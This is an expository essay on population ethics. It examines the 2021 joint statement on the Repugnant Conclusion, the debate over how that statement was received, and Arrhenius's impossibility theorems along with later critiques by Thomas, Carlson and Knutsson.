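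Arrhenius draws a different lesson from such cases, according to a footnote in Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* He rejects the broader requirement as too strong because it rules out so many theories, which leaves the narrower requirement in place. The addition cases also differ from the standard Repugnant Conclusion in that average utilitarianism favours the 10,000 people only because they raise an average lowered by the misery of others. It could not favour them if the unaffected group's average were at or above the newcomers' level. A critic could object to raising the average in this way and still regard the standard Repugnant Conclusion as a separate fault. The addition cases do show that average utilitarianism has less of an advantage over total utilitarianism than many philosophers had assumed.

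### Would the theories disagree in practice?

Another argument is that a theory that implies the Repugnant Conclusion need not recommend anything repugnant in practice, because a population as large as Z may never be possible. The statement cites the climate policy chapter that Arrhenius wrote with Budolfson and Spears. They were responding to the worry that governments cannot choose the right climate policy until someone settles population ethics. They associate this worry with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the philosopher John Broome.

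Arrhenius and colleagues give two replies. One is that the theories may agree about what to do. In their simplified example, total and average utilitarianism both rank complete decarbonisation first, although they disagree about how much worse 90 per cent would be. If the best climate policy is at the limit of the available options, which economists call a corner solution, a government can choose correctly without knowing which theory is true. Educating young women in poor countries might be a similar case. It could reduce births this century, but it could also raise average welfare and, by reducing the threat from climate change, increase the number of good lives in the long run.

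Whether climate policy has a corner solution is largely an empirical question. In a later chapter, *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (2022), Budolfson and Spears cite calculations of the best carbon tax under total and average utilitarianism. Under both theories, the best tax implied more ambitious cuts than governments were making, and very likely more than was politically feasible. But Arrhenius and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the best option may not be enough. A politician who has to trade climate policy against health care needs to know how much worse 95 per cent decarbonisation is than 100 per cent, and the theories can differ on that.

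Their other reply is to limit the principles of population ethics to populations below some enormous size, such as 10<sup>80</sup>, an estimate of the number of atoms in the universe. A theory could follow total utilitarianism up to that limit and leave larger populations unranked. It would not imply the Repugnant Conclusion, because if a population of very good lives is already near the limit, there might be no better population of lives barely worth living below the limit. The impossibility theorems would not apply directly either, since they assume that populations can be any size.

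This reply removes less of the problem than it seems to. Two thousand billion people is far below the limit of 10<sup>80</sup>, so a theory that follows total utilitarianism below that limit still ranks two thousand billion people at welfare 1 above 10 billion people at welfare 100. The theory avoids repugnant recommendations because nobody can bring about a choice between such populations, not because of the limit.

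If population theories agree in practice, the Repugnant Conclusion would be mostly harmless to policy. That agreement would bear on a theory's adequacy only if practical cases matter more than imaginary ones, as Zuber and colleagues suggest they might. For example, someone could adopt a critical-level theory because of what it implies about adding people in realistic cases, without considering the Repugnant Conclusion at all. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the claim that theories agree in practice, because practical cases cannot help anyone choose between theories that give the same answers in those cases.

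### Undefined lives and different people

The Repugnant Conclusion makes sense only if there is a line between lives worth living and lives that are not. Some signatories doubt that anyone can draw this line before choosing a theory of population ethics. If "worth living" means that a life makes the population better, then identifying such lives requires a theory, and the line cannot serve as an independent test of that theory.

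Broome defends a critical-level theory, but he sets the zero of his scale at the critical level. Spears and Budolfson explain that he therefore says his theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which he finds unintuitive but acceptable. Arrhenius agrees that the theory has this implication but calls it the *weak* repugnant conclusion, because a life just above Broome's zero may be well above the point at which life is worth living for the person.

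If the line between lives worth living and lives not worth living depends on a theory of population ethics, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion cannot be a requirement, since nobody can say which theories meet it. But a common definition of a neutral life, as one that is as good for the person as a life without any experiences, does not depend on such a theory. Anyone who accepts this definition can state the Repugnant Conclusion and reject it.

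The last argument appeals to person-affecting views, on which it is hard to rank A above Z when the two have no members in common. If a life barely worth living is the best life that anyone in Z could have had, such a view may give no reason to prefer A. Zuber and colleagues say that Z may then be at least as good as A, or as permissible. This is weaker than the Repugnant Conclusion, on which Z is *better*. At most, the argument shows that people who already hold such a view should not treat the result as refuting it, and it gives others little reason to change their minds.

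### Can conflicting arguments support the same claims?

Nobody can consistently accept all five arguments in their strongest forms. If the Repugnant Conclusion is ill-defined, for example, the impossibility proofs cannot show that it is true. A strict person-affecting theorist also rejects the claim that Z is better simply because it contains more welfare.

The conflict does not make the agreed claims inconsistent, just as two witnesses can agree that a suspect was not at the scene while disagreeing about where he was. The signatories' main claim needs only one sound argument, so a reader who is unsure about each argument can still find the claim likely. Suppose a reader gives a 30 per cent chance to the view that the proofs establish the conclusion and a 20 per cent chance to the view that the conclusion is ill-defined. If the two views cannot both be right, the reader should give a 50 per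 cent chance to one of them being right.

This reasoning works only for arguments that would support the claim. The appeal to practice supports it only with a further assumption about what theories are for, and the appeal to person-affecting views has force mainly for people who hold them. The statement also does not report how many signatories accept each argument, so readers cannot tell whether the agreement has substantial support from all five arguments or rests mostly on one or two.

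Zuber and colleagues close with a remark from a 2017 article in which Parfit called his earlier reasoning about the Repugnant Conclusion a "mistake", because philosophers cannot justifiably reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". The signatories admit that Parfit might never have accepted their three claims, and his remark does not commit him to them. On his view, opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion must find a fault in the arguments for it. He had tried to do so in 2016, arguing that most of these arguments wrongly assume that the values of very different lives are precisely comparable.

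## How the statement was received, and whether Arrhenius's theorems leave a problem standing

Dean Spears announced the 2021 statement on an online forum for effective altruists, people who look for the most effective ways to do good. Readers there argued more about whether philosophers should publish such a statement than about its claims. One critic agreed with every claim but thought publishing it was inappropriate. The critic believed that no journal would have accepted the paper without so many distinguished names on it, and that philosophers should persuade one another by argument, not by petition. Another reader found little argument in it and felt that it pressured anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to agree with the experts.

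Critics also pointed out that nobody had surveyed the field. The statement lists only people who agree with it, so readers can't tell whether thirty equally prominent philosophers would have signed a statement opposing it. One commenter imagined a junior researcher abandoning a promising idea about the Repugnant Conclusion because colleagues keep citing an expert consensus.

Defenders replied that the field needed to correct a bias. Parfit had given population ethics the task of avoiding the conclusion, the name implies that the conclusion is unacceptable, and most later work had taken the task for granted. The opposing arguments were years old, so no journal would print them again as new research, and one defender saw the joint statement as a last resort. Another conceded that philosophers who redirect a stale debate usually offer something better to work on, and that the statement offers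 little.

Spears answered that the paper's main claim is a position within population ethics, not only a call for a change of attention. He added that joint statements are common in other fields, such as climate research and his own field of sanitation in developing countries, and that population ethics has always included economists, who are used to writing together.

The critics are right that 29 signatures show nothing about how opinion is divided. But philosophers usually defend an adequacy condition by saying that nearly everyone accepts it, and a public list of specialists who don't accept it is evidence against that. The list is much weaker evidence about whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true.

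### Citations and later research

By the end of May 2026, five years after it appeared online, the statement by Zuber and colleagues had 41 citations in Scopus. That is a respectable number for a five-page philosophy paper, but it doesn't show how many of the citing authors agree. The field has not stopped treating avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion as a requirement, and in 2022 economists were still publishing theorems that included this requirement among their axioms.

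Two signatories, Spears and Stefánsson, have since weakened the case for variable value theories, which are rivals to total utilitarianism. *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (2024) examines two leading versions. If adding good lives is an improvement in at least one very undemanding case, and the number and welfare of all the people who ever live are set at plausible figures, both theories behave almost like total utilitarianism. They still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but they have other implications that should seem just as repugnant to anyone who rejects total utilitarianism only because of that conclusion.

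A signatory can agree with attacks on the Repugnant Conclusion itself, so such attacks are not replies to the statement. Ten years before the statement, Arrhenius had published a proof that population ethics still faces a problem even if theories are allowed to imply the conclusion, which is a more serious challenge.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, accepts that some philosophers are not convinced that a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He therefore starts from the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is worse. This is the claim that for any population with very high welfare, and any number of lives with very negative welfare, there is a better population that consists of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living.

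Total utilitarianism implies this too. A thousand people at welfare 100 have a total of 100,000. A thousand people at −100 and 300,000 people at 1 have a total of 200,000, so total utilitarianism ranks the second population higher. It would do so as long as there were more than 200,000 people at 1. More victims or worse torment would only raise that threshold.

Arrhenius thinks that someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion, by giving more weight to suffering than to happiness. If so, a theorem that relies on avoiding only the Very Repugnant Conclusion should trouble people who weren't troubled by the older theorems.

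### Five conditions that conflict

The theorem of 2011 has five adequacy conditions, and Arrhenius argues that no population axiology can meet them all.

- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other, then it is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** A slight gain for one person, even a very badly off one, never matters more than raising enough other people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives.
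- **Non-Elitism.** If one of the best-off people drops from 100 to 99 and enough people at 1 rise to 99, the result is at least as good.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of terrible lives so bad that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding them.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** Whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain group of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

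Total utilitarianism meets the first four conditions but fails Weak Quality Addition. Critical-level theories fail Weak Non-Sadism, because enough lives just below the critical level count as worse than any fixed number of terrible lives.

The table gives a simplified version of the conflict. Each population is at least as good as the one above it, according to the condition named.

| Population | Condition |
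|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 and 1,100 at 3 | (starting point) |
| 2,000 people at 100 and 100 at −100 | General Non-Extreme Priority |
| 2,000 people at 100 and 1,000,000 at 1 | Weak Non-Sadism |
| 1,002,000 people at 2 | Non-Elitism |
| 1,002,000 people at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance |

In the first move, 1,000 people rise from 3 to 100 while 100 people fall from 3 to −100. General Non-Extreme Priority covers only a slight loss for one person, so the proof applies it many times. A million people at 1 then replace the 100 terrible lives. Applying Non-Elitism repeatedly lowers the best-off to 2 and raises everyone else to 2, and the last move makes everybody better off.

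The last population is therefore better than the first. Both contain 1,100 people at 3, so adding another 1,000,900 people at 3 must be better than adding 1,000 people at 100. The figures are illustrative, but the four conditions guarantee that some such figures exist, however many excellent lives the first population contains.

Weak Quality Addition rules this out when combined with General Non-Extreme Priority. The second condition is needed because Weak Quality Addition concerns additions that include terrible lives, and the last population has none. Under General Non-Extreme Priority, enough excellent lives can make up for a group of terrible ones. So if adding excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones, a somewhat larger group of excellent lives is at least as good as the barely good lives alone.

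In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas found an error in this last step, which means the 2011 proof does not work as it stands, and he proved a slightly weaker theorem in its place. Arrhenius lets the group of terrible lives vary with the population that already exists, but in his proof he chooses the group to suit one population and then uses it with a larger one. In the repaired version, the same group must work for every existing population. Thomas thinks the conclusion one must accept to escape the repaired theorem is not much less repugnant, though he admits the difference is hard to grasp.

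Better information about welfare would not remove the conflict. The standard remedy for Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining individual preferences is to allow comparisons of welfare between people. Arrhenius points out that his own theorem already allows them, and that it would hold even if we knew everything about how well off each person is.

### What the theorem means for someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion

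The theorem leaves people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion with a different problem from the one Parfit started with. General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism together imply that tiny gains for enough people can outweigh terrible losses for a few. Suppose someone ranks 301,000 people at welfare 1 above 1,000 people at welfare 100. Then 1,000 of the 301,000 fall to −100, and the other 300,000 rise to 2. If the gains outweigh the losses here, the change is a further improvement, and the Very Repugnant Conclusion follows, because the resulting population ranks above the 1,000 people at 100.

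So a person who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion must also accept its worse version or deny that tiny gains can add up in this way. Arrhenius's suggestion to give suffering more weight does not avoid this choice. With any finite extra weight, enough tiny gains will still outweigh the suffering, and unlimited weight would violate General Non-Extreme Priority. The choice has little to do with population size, because the step from 301,000 people at 1 to the mixed population neither adds nor removes anyone.

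A total utilitarian will accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion and treat the theorem as one more argument for doing so. The signatories' reasons for distrusting intuition give this response some support, since the case again depends on a vast number of tiny benefits, but less than they give to accepting the original Repugnant Conclusion. People may underestimate what 300,000 small benefits amount to, but their horror at a thousand tormented lives doesn't depend on any mistake about large numbers.

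Knutsson (2024) denies that one person's happiness can ever make up for another's misery, and even that positive welfare exists. He therefore rejects the trade-offs that most of Arrhenius's theorems require, and regards the theorems as "non-issues" for views like his. He thinks philosophers had published largely correct answers by the 1990s, and that the field looks unsolved partly because the people who choose to write about it are those who find it unsolved.

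Knutsson's position is consistent, and it shows that the theorem has no force against someone who finds General Non-Extreme Priority immoral. But he also accepts that the best possible population is an empty one. Many people would find that at least as hard to believe as the Repugnant Conclusion, but he thinks it is correct and no objection to a theory that implies it. A related complaint is that such views make it wrong to have children. He replies that it is hardly an argument against a view that most people find it implausible. The signatories who distrust the intuition that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant give a similar reply to their own opponents.

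### Do small steps bridge every difference?

The proof moves between excellent and barely good lives in small steps of welfare, each of which Thomas compares to the benefit of eating a gram of chocolate. It assumes that a finite number of these steps connects any two welfare levels. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, drops this assumption and constructs a theory that meets all five conditions.

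In Carlson's example a life has two scores, one for higher goods and one for lower goods. Lives are ranked by the higher-goods score, and the lower-goods score only breaks ties. Excellent lives score far above zero on higher goods, terrible lives score far below zero, and lives barely worth living score zero. The theory adds up each score across the population and compares the totals in the same way, higher goods first. Adding excellent lives is then always better than adding terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones, as Weak Quality Addition requires. The argument in the table fails at the levelling step, because no number of people rising from 1 to 2 makes up for the loss of all the higher goods. Non-Elitism still holds, since it concerns only slight losses, and no series of slight losses takes a person from an excellent life to a barely good one.

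Carlson defends the idea by considering a life of only mild pleasure. Each extra second seems to make the life slightly better. If finitely many steps of that size could make up any difference in how good two lives are, then some finite number of seconds of mild pleasure would make a life at least as good as the best one imaginable, with all its friendship, knowledge and achievement, which many people find unbelievable.

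In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius (2022) argues, much as he did against superior goods, that an excellent life will be no better than any given mediocre life if it loses enough minutes or gains enough minor pains. Someone who denies this must say that at some point a minor pain lowers a life's value far more than a minor pain should. Carlson suggests that very good lives combine many kinds of good, and that gaining or losing a whole kind cannot be an arbitrarily slight change. But friendship and knowledge can diminish gradually, so it is hard to say where the sudden drop would come. Carlson has shown that the theorem depends on a substantial assumption about welfare, but not that the assumption is false.

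In the same chapter, Arrhenius replies to Parfit's last proposal, that two populations may be only imprecisely comparable when different values favor different populations, for instance when one has more welfare and the other has better art and deeper friendships. Arrhenius had himself urged this form of the idea on Parfit. He accepts that it might block one route to the Repugnant Conclusion, in which each step lowers everyone's quality of life a little and adds more people.

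He doubts that it blocks the others. A life with sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering might be barely worth living overall and still contain all the best things in life. A vast population of such lives would lose none of those things, so the conflict of values Parfit relied on would not arise. And if that population is better than one of excellent lives, Egalitarian Dominance implies that a population of drab but slightly better lives is better still. Non-Elitism is a further difficulty because it concerns a trade-off between a slight loss for one well-off person and gains at least as large for many people who are worse off. Even if the comparison is imprecise when one person gains, it should become clear once enough people do.

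### Doubts about adding people

Philosophers have also questioned Weak Non-Sadism, although it looks undeniable. Its appeal depends on the idea that adding good lives does no harm, which many opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion already reject. Suppose one of them believes that adding enough people at welfare level 1 to a trillion people at 100 makes the outcome worse than Z, in which everyone has a life barely worth living. Adding a thousand people at −100 to the same trillion would be a tragedy for the thousand, but almost everyone would still have an excellent life, and the outcome might well be better than Z. In that case, adding the terrible lives is better than adding the good ones. The same argument applies to any number of terrible lives that Weak Non-Sadism specifies, because one can always imagine a much larger population with excellent lives.

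This objection has prompted a further theorem, which uses a condition that is harder to reject. The condition is that a large enough population of terrible lives, with nobody else in existence, is worse than any population of good lives. Critical-level theories violate even this. With the level at 10, a thousand people at −100 count as −110,000 and 20,000 people at 1 count as −180,000, so the good lives come out worse. But the newer theorem also needs a stricter version of Weak Quality Addition, in which the number of excellent lives must stay the same whatever population already exists. Opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion can therefore escape the 2011 theorem by giving up less than Arrhenius supposed, but they then face the newer one.

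### Scepticism or a false condition?

Arrhenius's options include moral scepticism, as well as dropping a condition or explaining the proofs away. The signatories reject scepticism as a response to proofs of the Repugnant Conclusion. Taken literally, their claim does not cover the 2011 theorem, which does not require theories to avoid that conclusion.

In 2011 Arrhenius came close to the sceptical response. He said that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false. Since justification arguably requires consistency, he wrote, "we would thus seem to be forced to conclude" that no moral theory can be justified. Arrhenius and colleagues say more cautiously that this "may appear" to follow, and add that we would then lack the tools to compare climate policies that lead to different populations.

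The sceptical conclusion does not follow from the inconsistency alone. A theory that drops one of the five conditions can be consistent, and it is unjustified only if justification requires all five. A commenter on the forum made the sceptic's case better by arguing that the more intuitions philosophers have to give up, the less reason they have to trust the rest. That is a fair point, but the theorem requires only a limited loss of confidence. If at least one of the five conditions is false, a person's confidence in them can average at most 80 per cent. Someone who was 95 per cent sure of each has to become less sure, but can still think each is probably true. The signatories' position is stronger on this point, although they do not help decide which condition to drop.

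Arrhenius does not seem to have commented on the statement directly. The Institute for Futures Studies lists his publications and a selection of his talks up to 2025, and none of the titles refers to it. He has continued to work with Stefánsson, one of the signatories. He was still speaking about the theorems in September 2025, when he gave a talk at McGill University called "Impossibility Theorems and Moral Justification".
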